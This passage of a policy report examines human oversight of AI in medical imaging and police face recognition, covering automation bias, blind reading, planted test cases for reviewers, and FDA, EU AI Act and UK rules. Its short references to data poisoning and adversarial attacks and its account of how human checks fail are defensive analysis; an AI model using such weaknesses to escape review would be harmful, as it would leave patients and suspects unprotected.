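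### People also err without AI

Defenders of these systems reply that unaided people also make many mistakes, and the figures for face matching support them. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, found that officers comparing a photograph with the person in front of them accepted 14% of fraudulent photographs. Hua's volunteers were right 65% of the time alone and 79% with the system's help. The system's underlying algorithm matched every pair correctly, but the researchers deliberately made the system give wrong answers on six pairs, which lowered its accuracy to 92%.

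Radiologists also vary widely, with sensitivity without AI ranging from 20% to 93% in Yu's study. Pesapane cites a July 2026 study in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. The large screening trials are needed to determine whether patients do better overall, because reader studies that concentrate on the model's mistakes cannot show this.

The reply is a good argument for using the software, but it undermines the assurance that a person will catch the software's errors. If people are much worse than the algorithm at comparing faces, asking an officer to compare them again is a weak safeguard. Hua's volunteers would have been more accurate if they had accepted all of the system's answers. They failed to correct most of its mistakes and overruled it when it was right.

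Comparing error rates also leaves out how police find their suspects. A witness who misidentifies someone usually picks from a few people whom police already had some reason to suspect. A face search can make a suspect of a woman a thousand miles away solely because she looks like the culprit, so a match needs more corroboration than an ordinary tip.

### What makes a human check useful

A checker most needs evidence that does not depend on the model's output. For an arrest, this means evidence that could show the match is wrong. Lipps's bank records would have done so, and phone location data or a call to an employer might too. For a scan, it might be an earlier image, a different kind of scan or an examination of the patient. A second officer, whom the EU requires for some face matches, adds little if he compares the same two pictures and knows the first officer's decision. Howard, Rabbitt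 and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, found that a previous decision swayed 376 volunteers whether they thought it came from a computer or a person.

The first judgement should therefore be blind. A radiologist can record her reading before she sees the AI's, and an officer can compare faces without seeing the software's similarity scores or ranking. Because the readers in Milan abandoned so many correct first answers, the software should also lock the first reading and send disagreements to someone else. Hua and colleagues cite evidence that combining independent decisions from people and algorithms can be more accurate than either alone. This adds work, since every disagreement needs a third opinion. Blind reading is also impossible with triage software, because a film's place at the top of the queue reveals the model's result.

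A reviewer needs enough time to reach a view and, if they disagree with the model, the power to stop any action based on its output. In Baltimore County, the reviewers could cancel the alert but could not stop the response to it. A radiologist who has 20 seconds per film, or whose manager questions every disagreement with the software, can overrule it only in theory.

Hospitals and police forces should also measure how often staff overrule the system, but the override rate alone is hard to interpret. If the software is wrong on 2% of cases and staff overrule it on 2%, they may be catching all of its errors or none of them. Rising agreement between staff and software is a sign of trouble if the software has not improved. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study, looked for this by having each reader review 180 chest X-rays over ten sessions in three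 months.

A more direct test is to plant known errors among the real cases and count how many staff catch, with a safeguard so that no planted case affects a patient or leads to an arrest. White and colleagues suggested something similar for passport offices, because real fraud is rare and people get worse at spotting things they seldom see. An accurate model is similarly hard to supervise because its errors are too rare to keep anyone alert. In a police force, the planted cases should be close lookalikes from the force's own database. If an officer confirms most of them as matches, his agreement with the software should not count towards a warrant.

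## Approval of imaging AI as a medical device

A regulator has usually allowed the maker to sell a model before a hospital can test how its radiologists work with it. The evidence the maker must provide depends on the country and on how risky the regulator considers the product. Most imaging AI in the United States reached the market because it resembled an earlier product, and few makers have tested whether their products improve patients' health.

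### The FDA's three routes

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes. All devices are subject to general controls, such as rules on registration and labelling. Class II devices usually must also meet special controls, which the FDA writes for a specific type of device and which can include performance tests. Under the FDA's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021), a device goes into class III if too little is known to place it in a lower class and it supports life, is important for preventing ill health or could pose an unreasonable risk.

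| Route | What the maker has to show | Usual evidence for imaging software |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | The device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market | Tests on stored scans, and sometimes a study of radiologists reading with and without the software |
| De Novo | A new type of low- or moderate-risk device is reasonably safe and effective | Similar tests, which the FDA weighs without an earlier device for comparison |
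| Premarket approval | A class III device is reasonably safe and effective | Usually clinical studies, with a closer review of manufacturing |

For a 510(k) submission in the US, the maker chooses a similar device already on sale, called the predicate (*FDA's How to Find and Effectively Use Predicate Devices*). The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the device must be as safe and effective as the predicate. This process lets a company rely more on the predicate's safety record and less on new clinical evidence (Gaffney, 2014, *FDA Issues Guidance on 'Substantial Equivalence' Process*).

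A De Novo review is a "standalone determination" that weighs a device's probable benefits against its risks, according to NIH's *De Novo Pre Submission Meetings* (2023). In 2018 the FDA used this route for ContaCT, software that alerts a specialist to a suspected stroke on a CT scan. Its maker, Viz.ai, submitted a retrospective study of 300 scans comparing the algorithm with two neuroradiologists. It also submitted evidence that the software could notify a specialist sooner than normal practice would. The decision created a new class II category, so makers of later triage products could use ContaCT as a predicate.

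More than 96% of AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, according to an American Hospital Association figure in 24x7, a trade magazine for hospital equipment staff. Most common imaging tasks now have a predicate, and a 510(k) is generally cheaper and quicker than the alternatives. In 2020 the FDA also moved programs that mark suspicious spots on mammograms and certain other images from class III down to class II, so new ones no longer need premarket approval.

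Comparison with a predicate is weaker evidence when the two devices were tested on different scans. A new product that finds 92% of collapsed lungs in one collection may be worse than a predicate that found 90% in another, if the second collection contained more small collapses. Small losses can also accumulate. If reviewers accepted every product that came within two percentage points of its predicate, sensitivity could fall from 92% to 82% over five generations. A special control that sets a minimum sensitivity would prevent this, provided the test scans are hard enough.

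The hospital association argues that the 510(k) route is too restrictive because it limits how many uses a maker can seek approval for at one time, which slows the adoption of software that could recognise many conditions. It suggests that makers could submit detailed monitoring plans in exchange for a simpler clearance process.

### Published evidence and recalls

Several teams have examined the evidence for authorised devices. In a 2024 paper, *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated*, Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues reviewed 521 authorisations. They found no published clinical validation for 226 devices (43%), and only 22 had been tested in a randomised trial. Lunde more recently found evidence for a much smaller share of devices, but counted only registered prospective trials, so the two figures do not show a decline.

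A maker that has published no studies may still have tested its device and given the results to the FDA in confidential files. Hospitals don't see those files, so they usually have to rely on the public summary to learn whether the test patients resembled their own.

The main study of recalls is *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, which Lee, Patel and colleagues published in 2025. Of the 950 AI devices they examined, 60 (6.3%) had been recalled, some repeatedly, for a total of 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, although part of that concentration was inevitable because many of the devices were still new.

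Devices without reported clinical validation tended to have more recalls. Better testing before sale might have caught some of the faults, but this association doesn't prove it, since makers that skip clinical studies may also write worse software. Publicly traded companies sold just over half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. One possible reason is pressure from investors to launch early, and another is that large companies have more customers to notice and report faults.

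A recall can mean anything from patching software to removing a machine, so 6.3% is not the share of devices that harmed patients. A device that has not been recalled may also work poorly. If a triage model gradually misses more collapsed lungs at one hospital, nobody will recall it unless someone there compares its output with the radiologists' final reports.

### Updates agreed in advance

A maker normally has to apply to the FDA again if it changes its model in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker update an AI device without reapplying, within limits the agency approved in advance. The first such plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorised them, according to the law firm Covington's alert *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical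 Devices* (2026).

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (final guidance, August 2025) recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects on benefit and risk. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the original application, whichever of the three routes the maker uses.

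Suppose the maker of the collapsed-lung software plans to add another make of X-ray machine. Its plan could require a test on 400 films of collapsed lungs taken on that make of machine and not used in training. The maker could release the retrained model only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was above 85%. A model that detected 360 of the 400 collapses would pass, with a lower end of about 87%, while one that detected 350 would fail, with a lower end of about 84%. The plan would need similar limits for specificity and for performance on the older machines.

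The maker could not use this plan to offer the software for children or to let hospitals stop having radiologists read films the model had not flagged. Either change would alter the intended use, so the maker would have to apply again however good the test results were.

Repeated testing can weaken such a plan. With 400 films and a true sensitivity of 90%, chance typically shifts the measured sensitivity by about 1.5 percentage points. If a maker tests 20 equally good versions on the same films and releases the one that scores highest, its score will be partly luck. A good plan would limit the number of attempts or require fresh films for the final test.

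In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which goes beyond change control plans to cover devices from design to use in hospitals. It includes advice on describing the intended use, validating performance, designing the user interface and handling cybersecurity, according to the American Medical Association's *The states are stepping up on health AI regulation*. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reported one group's objection that the draft "encourages, but does not require" monitoring after sale.

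The FDA does not appear to have finalised this guidance. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on its B-list, for documents the agency intends to publish if resources allow, and that fiscal year ended on 30 September 2026. The draft is still a useful guide to what reviewers want, but it is not binding. Even final FDA guidance is a recommendation, although a maker that ignores it has to persuade reviewers that another approach is just as good.

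### The 2026 paper on generative AI

Generative AI, which no authorised device yet uses, is harder to test than earlier models. A triage model returns one number for each X-ray, so a tester can compare it with the right answer. A model that drafts a report can describe the same X-ray correctly in many ways, or get one detail wrong in an otherwise excellent paragraph.

On 18 August the FDA asked for comments on its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is neither guidance nor a proposed policy. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the main concern raised in the paper, that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical".

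*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) proposes judging risk along two axes. The first is how independently the software acts, which has four levels: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting alone. The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. In radiology, software that explains the terms in a finished report might be low on both axes. Software that signed off chest X-rays as normal without a radiologist would be near the top of both, because a missed cancer could be fatal.

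Report drafting is harder to classify. A radiologist reviews the draft, but text that describes a large collapsed lung and recommends a drain clearly directs someone to act. According to the law firm Hall Render's summary, *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA treats directiveness as a matter of degree. An output can become more directive by being more specific, even if it avoids words like "recommend". Adding a disclaimer that tells the patient to talk to a doctor may not make it less directive.

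The FDA is considering a method for gathering evidence before sale, modelled on the assessment of medical trainees. The maker would first test the finished product's clinical skill, safe behaviour and communication with fixed tests, whose scoring rules and pass marks are set beforehand. It would then confirm the results in realistic conditions. One option is shadow deployment, in which the software processes current cases but staff do not act on its output. Others include tests on past patients' records, expert review of real cases and a prospective study. The FDA does not suggest that every product would need a prospective trial.

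Shadow deployment suits report drafting well. A hospital could generate drafts for several thousand X-rays while its radiologists wrote their own reports, then have other experts judge the disagreements. This would measure the model's errors on local patients without exposing anyone to them. The hospital would need a further study, in which radiologists worked with the drafts, to find out whether they would overlook the model's mistakes, as readers in Nottingham did when AI missed a cancer.

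Many products will depend on a foundation model, a general-purpose model from another company whose training the device maker cannot inspect. The FDA suggests that the company could voluntarily file confidential information about its model with the agency, which device makers could cite in their applications. The device maker would still have to prove that its finished product was safe. It would also have to detect changes in the foundation model, which are difficult to describe in advance in a change control plan.

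The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Lenz points out that FDA guidance already allows this for some devices but that, in her experience, the agency has been reluctant to do so. She also thinks the monitoring proposals may require new legal powers. Without those powers, the FDA could authorise a product on a promise of monitoring that it would struggle to enforce.

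MedTech Dive reports that companies in the FDA's TEMPO pilot programme can collect data from real use while exempt from the usual authorisation requirement. One of these companies offers therapy through phone calls with an AI voice.

### What doctors and business want changed

The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The American Medical Association called for oversight that matches the level of risk, protects patients and supports responsible innovation. Its chief executive, John Whyte, has been more definite about testing before use. Writing about a Utah pilot of autonomous prescribing, he said doctors must trust that systems "have been rigorously evaluated before they are integrated into patient care", as Henry reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*. That requirement is hard to reconcile with accepting much more uncertainty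 before sale.

Other comments concerned who should answer for mistakes. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing healthcare providers want makers to be responsible for safety and performance, because makers are best equipped to evaluate the tools. Makers are best equipped to evaluate the model's design and training data, but only the hospital can test the product on its own scanners and patients, so it can't leave all the checking to the maker.

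The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the country's largest business lobby, supports the two axes but wants clear criteria and worked examples for placing a product on them. Without these, two makers could describe similar products differently. The Chamber also opposes using the grid as an unofficial new set of device classes. Nor does it want a small difference in position to cause a large jump in requirements, since makers would then design products to avoid crossing a boundary instead of reducing the risk. Covington similarly criticizes the paper for not explaining how the grid relates to classes I to III or how much evidence each part of the grid would require.

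The Chamber also dislikes the word "competency", because it could suggest that software that passes a set of tests has general, human-like ability. It prefers testing each task under the declared conditions of use and recording where the system fails. This approach is better for imaging, since a model that writes excellent reports on pneumonia may still miss rib fractures.

Its request that the FDA take account of any qualified human reviewer needs more caution, because radiologists often accept a model's wrong answer. The FDA could give credit for human review when the maker has measured how many of the model's errors typical users catch.

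### What breakthrough status leaves open

The report-drafting tools from Aidoc and Harrison.ai that received breakthrough status in 2026 have not gone through this process. The FDA grants the status when a device could reasonably be expected to diagnose or treat a serious condition more effectively and meets at least one further criterion, such as having no approved alternative. The maker does not have to show that the device is safe and effective before receiving the status, which gives it earlier and more frequent contact with reviewers.

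Only 16% of devices with the FDA's breakthrough designation have received marketing authorisation, according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*. The rest have not all failed, since some are still in development, but the designation is a poor guide to whether a product will reach hospitals soon.

Harrison.ai's own results are promising, but the main safety questions remain open. In a pilot study, radiologists who saw a draft finished their reports in 49% less time. In internal tests on 14 important findings, the drafts contained on average 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed. A draft can help only if the radiologist accepts its correct additions and rejects its false ones, and neither figure measures that. The time saving could be a warning sign if radiologists were checking the images less carefully.

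### Europe's classes and independent assessors

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, in force for new devices since May 2021, the maker must show that its device meets a list of safety and performance requirements, not that it resembles an earlier product. The maker supports this with a clinical evaluation and then puts a CE mark on the device. The device's risk class depends largely on the harm a wrong output could cause.

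| Class | Software in this class | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| I | Medical software outside the categories below | The maker |
| IIa | Informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment | A notified body |
| IIb | As IIa, but a wrong decision could seriously harm health or lead to surgery | A notified body |
| III | As IIa, but a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm | A notified body, with the closest scrutiny |

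A notified body is an independent organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has approved to assess devices. It checks the maker's quality system and technical files, and issues the certificate needed for sale. Most software that helps to diagnose disease from scans is in class IIa or above. The maker chooses and pays the notified body, which gives that body a commercial reason to be lenient, so national authorities have to supervise these bodies closely.

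AI products for radiology have often carried a CE mark without peer-reviewed evidence of efficacy. In 2021 van Leeuwen and colleagues found no such evidence for 64 of 100 products on the European market. Many had been certified under the older, looser rules. In a 2025 follow-up, Antonissen and colleagues found evidence for about two-thirds of 173 products, a considerable improvement. However, a published paper may show only that the software is accurate on stored scans.

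On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed to lighten the regulation. The European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* (2025) reports that an official evaluation had found some procedures too complex and costly, and that notified bodies were applying the same rules differently. The proposal would simplify requirements, especially for low- and medium-risk devices, create adaptable routes for breakthrough technologies and coordinate the supervision of notified bodies. It is expected to save €3.3 billion a year, including €2.4 billion in administrative costs.

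More consistent supervision would help patients as well as manufacturers, because companies could no longer benefit from choosing the most lenient assessor. Lighter requirements are riskier for imaging software, because its medium-risk products include tools whose errors can delay a cancer diagnosis. The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025) would also amend the list that determines how the EU AI Act applies to devices.

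The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must both agree before any of this becomes law. They do not appear to have adopted it, so makers still have to meet the existing requirements.

### Britain's older rules

Great Britain still regulates medical devices under regulations from 2002, which are based on the EU directives that preceded the Medical Device Regulation. Under these rules, some software that the EU now places in class IIa or above can remain in class I, where the manufacturer declares its own compliance. The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has said it intends to move such software into higher classes.

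The MHRA also accepts CE-marked devices, so a product that a European notified body has assessed can go on sale in Britain without a second full assessment. This spares manufacturers duplicate work, but any weakening of the European rules would affect British patients too.

The MHRA has experimented before writing rules for new kinds of AI. Since 2024, its AI Airlock programme has worked with a small number of manufacturers to find out which evidence is hard to produce under current rules and how to test products safely. In September 2025, the MHRA launched a national commission to advise on a new framework for AI in healthcare. Until new rules take effect, an NHS hospital buying class I software should ask for the manufacturer's test results, because an independent assessor may not have seen them.

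## The EU AI Act and the rules for facial recognition

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers both software that reads medical scans and cameras that search crowds for faces, while medical device law covers only the first. The Act bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Most of those requirements do not apply yet, and the technical standards that would make them precise are mostly unfinished.

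### Which systems are high-risk

Imaging software is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. That includes most software in class IIa and above, but not class I tools.

The Act classes face recognition as high-risk because Annex III, its list of sensitive uses, includes remote biometric identification. This means identifying people at a distance by comparing them with a database, either live or after the event. It does not include one-to-one checks, such as those at passport gates.

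Software that detects guns in camera images identifies objects rather than people, and no entry in Annex III clearly covers it. This gap is serious because a false alarm from such software led armed police to handcuff a boy in Baltimore County.

### What makers must do before sale

The requirements for scans and faces are the same, and most fall on the maker.

| Requirement | What the maker must do | What the Act leaves open |
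|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Find and reduce foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, and test against pass marks set in advance | Where to set the pass marks, and how much risk may remain |
| Data (Article 10) | Use relevant, sufficiently representative data and check it for bias | How many patients or faces each group needs |
| Records (Articles 11 and 12) | Document the design and make the system log events automatically | How detailed most logs must be |
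| Human oversight (Article 14) | Enable staff to understand, override and stop the system | How many of its errors staff must catch |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Reach an "appropriate" level of each and state the accuracy in the instructions | What level is appropriate |

Article 15 requires makers to build systems that are resilient to accidental faults and, where appropriate, to take measures against deliberate attacks through data poisoning and adversarial examples. But the Act does not specify how large an alteration a model must withstand, or whether passing a test is enough.

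The four products tested on Danish X-rays missed between 10% and 37% of collapsed lungs. Under Article 15, each maker could declare its own figure and argue that it was appropriate. If a maker has to set the pass mark before the test, it can't lower the mark afterwards, but it can still choose a low one.

The Act is vague for good reason, because the same articles apply to software that marks exams or sorts job applications, and no single error rate would suit them all. Even within radiology, a triage tool can tolerate more misses than software that signs off scans on its own. Numerical limits still have to be set, and the Act leaves this to standards, manufacturers and assessors.

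The human oversight rule in Article 14 is also weaker than it looks, because it requires only that the people overseeing a system can remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since experienced NHS readers were more likely to miss a cancer when the AI had missed it.

The rule on records is much more specific for face recognition. The log must show when each search began and ended, which database the system searched, which images produced a match and who verified the match. A defence lawyer could use such a log to find out about a face search that a detective had not fully explained to a court, as allegedly happened in Kentucky.

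A 2026 amendment makes it easier to check whether a system errs more often for some groups than for others. Makers and users of high-risk systems may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias, according to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. They must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. A hospital could check whether its triage software misses more disease in one group of patients, but the amendment doesn't require it to.

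### The missing standards

Harmonised standards are meant to turn words like "appropriate" into technical specifications. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write these standards, as its *General FAQ* explains. A maker that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to have met the matching requirement.

The Commission requested the standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, due by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025). When the briefing was last updated, in October 2026, only one harmonised standard was available and the rest were still in development.

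That standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), published by the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, calls it a "fundamental step towards regulatory compliance". Makers have been able to rely on it since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard sets out how a company should organise its work but does not specify how accurate a model has to be.

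Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, gives two reasons for the delay. The committee is one of the largest and most diverse in European standardisation and has to reach consensus. The Commission also asked for standards in areas with no existing state of the art. Robustness is probably one of these areas, since researchers can prove only that a model resists very small alterations, and no test for broader robustness yet exists for the committee to standardise.

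The committee's work is also hard for outsiders to follow. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Transparency matters because the committee will in effect decide how many errors are acceptable, which lawmakers left open.

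Standards also affect who checks a face recognition system. Under Article 43, a maker can assess its own system only if it has applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise an outside body must assess it, and for police systems that body is a public authority. Once the standards exist, a maker that follows them in full can assess even a police system itself. A notified body will still have to assess medical imaging software, because medical device law requires it.

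### The new timetable

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements, partly because the standards were late.

The Official Journal, which is authoritative, dates the European Parliament's position on the EU omnibus to 16 June 2026 and the Council's decision to 29 June, though European Parliament Research gives 29 May as the adoption date. The regulation was signed on 8 July and published on 24 July. The Parliament passed it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

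| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on live face recognition by police in public, with exceptions | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk requirements for uses listed in Annex III, including face recognition | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk requirements for AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |

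A maker that sells one unit of a product before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the Act's requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A chest X-ray tool that first goes on sale in July 2028 could therefore remain exempt for years. The exemption gives the maker a reason to put off a major improvement, because that would bring the whole product under the Act.

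Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. This clearly includes police face search systems, but it is less clear whether it includes software sold to public hospitals.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU has only postponed the problem. She thinks the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the omnibus's changes are "more cosmetic than real". She is right that the delay leaves the requirements mostly unchanged. But the table of requirements suggests a different problem, which is that makers cannot tell how much the Act requires. Finished standards would help, and the delay is useful only if they arrive before the new dates.

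### Whether medical devices should stay in the Act

Medical device makers have been trying to avoid a second set of rules. Device law already requires them to manage risks, run a quality system, evaluate the device clinically and monitor it after sale. They argue that the AI Act makes them document much of this twice, for the same notified bodies, and that the cost delays products that would help patients. Speakers at an industry conference also called for a simpler framework, according to RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*.

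In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B of Annex I, the Act's list of regulated products. The high-risk requirements apply to products in Section B only when the EU writes them into the law for that type of product.

The omnibus agreement of May 2026 kept medical devices in Section A, where the requirements will apply directly from August 2028. Wery (2026), in *IA : que prévoit l’accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?*, counts the removal of double regulation among the results of the agreement, but only machinery moved to Section B.

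The omnibus gives device makers a narrower concession. By August 2027 the Commission must specify which of the Act's requirements it will limit because product law already gives equal or better protection. It may limit them only if overall protection does not fall. Makers can also include the AI requirements in their existing risk and quality systems.

The reform of EU medical device law could still exempt devices from the AI Act. The European Parliament's health committee has adopted a position that keeps most of the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, responded that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. It had already warned in September of a "sector exit" for medical devices, according to *EU-Beratungen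 zu MDR/IVDR* (2026).

*Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* raises a concern about independent checks under the rest of the reform. According to Trevino, the proposal would also relax the classification of certain devices and end the fixed five-year cycle for renewing certificates.

Both sides have money at stake, since the testing companies sell the assessments that makers want to avoid. The makers are right about quality systems and general risk management, where the two laws overlap heavily. Their case is weaker on AI-specific risks, because device law requires software to be reliable and secure but has no rules on poisoned data or on whether training images represent the patients. The narrower concession would deal with the overlap and keep the AI Act's rules on those risks.

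The omnibus obliges the Commission to write requirements equivalent to the AI Act's into machinery law by August 2028. If medical devices move to Section B without a similar obligation and deadline, patients could be left with neither the Act's direct requirements nor equivalent ones in device law.

Notified bodies for devices must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, but this uncertainty may make some hesitate to hire AI specialists for work that might disappear.

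### The European ban on live searches by police

The strictest rule in the Act already applies. Since February 2025 police in the EU have not been allowed to identify people live in public places by their faces or other biometric features, except for three purposes:

- searching for missing people or for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
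- finding a suspect in a serious crime from a fixed list, which includes murder, rape and drug trafficking, if the maximum sentence is at least four years

Even then, police may look only for specific people. They need prior approval from a court or an independent authority, and must assess the effect on people's rights. In an emergency they can start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours, but they must stop and delete the data if approval is refused. The country must also have passed a law allowing the exception.

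The Metropolitan Police's practice in London would be hard to reconcile with these rules. The force's watchlists hold thousands of entries and include people under court orders whom officers only want to check. Checking them is not one of the three purposes.

The ban on live facial recognition covers its use by or for the police, so companies can still develop and sell the technology. The ban doesn't cover live recognition by shops, although data protection law restricts it. A separate ban applies to anyone who builds face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or CCTV, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*.

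### Searches after the event and the two-person rule

Police can still search for a face after the event, and the Act's rules for these searches do not apply until December 2027. Police will then need approval from a court or administrative authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours. They will not need it for a first attempt to identify a possible suspect from evidence directly linked to the crime. This exception is large because it covers the usual search, in which a detective has a picture from a security camera but no name. The search that led police in Fargo to Angela Lipps would probably not have needed approval under these rules.

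Article 14's verification rule also starts in December 2027 and bars anyone from acting on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can exempt police and border agencies if lawmakers consider the rule disproportionate, so a country could remove this check in cases where a mistake can lead to an arrest.

In the earlier example of close lookalikes, a second officer whose errors were independent of the first officer's would raise the probability of a correct match from 67% to 80%. The standard on human oversight could secure that gain by requiring the second officer to decide without knowing the first officer's answer.

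For both live and later searches, the Act forbids police from relying solely on the system's output to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone, so they must still investigate.

### Britain's court rulings and unfinished framework

Britain has no law specifically for police face recognition. Police rely on their general powers, and data protection, human rights and equality law limit what they can do.

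The most important ruling came in August 2020, when the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, had brought the case. The force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, and its data protection assessment was inadequate. The force had also failed to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

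The court's finding on bias comes close to requiring police to test the software before using it. The maker had kept its training data confidential, but the court held that this did not release the force from its own duty. A police force in Britain therefore can't rely only on a supplier's assurance that its product treats groups equally. But the ruling did not set an acceptable error rate, and no regulator checks the evidence before a force starts using the software. Police later searched the national database at a setting that their own chiefs knew was biased.

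The Metropolitan Police have since won a similar case. Officers stopped Shaun Thompson near London Bridge in 2024 after a false match. He and Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch argued that the force's policy still gave officers too much freedom to choose where to use live recognition. The High Court rejected the challenge in 2026. The result shows that a force can make live recognition lawful without new legislation by tightening its own rules, but not that the software is accurate.

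The UK government consulted on a dedicated legal framework for facial recognition from December 2025 to February 2026. It asked when police should be able to use the technology, who should authorise it and whether a new body should oversee it. Police are expanding live facial recognition in London, but Parliament does not appear to have passed a law setting the rules since the consultation.

### State and city rules in the United States

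The United States has no general federal law on police face recognition. NIST tests algorithms, but developers submit them voluntarily, and a police department can buy one that NIST has not tested. In April 2025 the White House told federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it. That instruction allows waivers and does not bind state or city police, who make most arrests.

Some states and cities have set their own rules. San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019, and Boston did the same in 2020. Washington State requires agencies to test a system in operational conditions before using it for decisions with legal effects. This is closer to requiring proof before use than anything in British law, because the test has to reflect the agency's actual cameras and lighting.

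Virginia went further by setting a numerical standard. Since 2022, it has allowed its police to use only algorithms that found at least 98% of true matches in a NIST test and performed similarly across racial groups and sexes. Unlike the European requirements, this rule is easy to check. But the 98% threshold doesn't limit false matches, so a better law would also cap the false match rate.

Elsewhere, police departments mostly write their own policies. When Detroit settled a wrongful-arrest lawsuit in 2024, its police department agreed not to arrest anyone based on a face match alone. Such policies govern what officers do with a match but seldom require evidence about the software. They are also easy to break, as the arrests in other cities suggest.

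### Review before sale in one field but not the other

Companies that sell software for detecting collapsed lungs must comply with medical device law almost everywhere, whereas those that sell face searches to the police often have to meet only the police's own requirements.

| Place | Software that reads scans | Police face searches |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | A notified body assesses most products before sale | Live use banned with exceptions; no AI Act assessment before sale until December 2027 |
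| Great Britain | Device rules apply, but makers of some class I software assess themselves | No regulator's approval; each force must check for bias |
| United States | The FDA reviews most products before sale | No federal approval; a few states require tests and some cities ban use |

Before selling a medical imaging product, the maker has to declare an intended use and show test results to a reviewer who can refuse authorisation, whereas nobody had the power to refuse the algorithm in the UK police database. Review before sale still does not guarantee good evidence, and many authorised imaging products have none that a hospital can read.

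## Assurance cases and the technical standards behind them

A hospital may have a maker's test results, security report and clinical studies but still not know whether together they justify using the product. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. An assurance case that deals only with safety is called a safety case. Engineers have long written assurance cases for nuclear plants, railways and military equipment.

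### What a case contains

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "this software finds at least 90% of collapsed lungs in adults at this hospital". Evidence is something a reviewer can inspect, such as a test report or a server log. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, such as why last year's X-rays should be representative of next year's. An assumption is a statement the argument uses without proof, such as "the hospital will keep the same X-ray machines".

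The writer of an assurance case splits a large claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for a piece of evidence to support. Many writers draw the result as a tree in a standard notation, with claims at the top, evidence at the bottom and assumptions at the side. A reviewer can then trace which claims fail if an assumption is false. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that the argument holds only under the conditions it was written for.

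### The six stages of AMLAS

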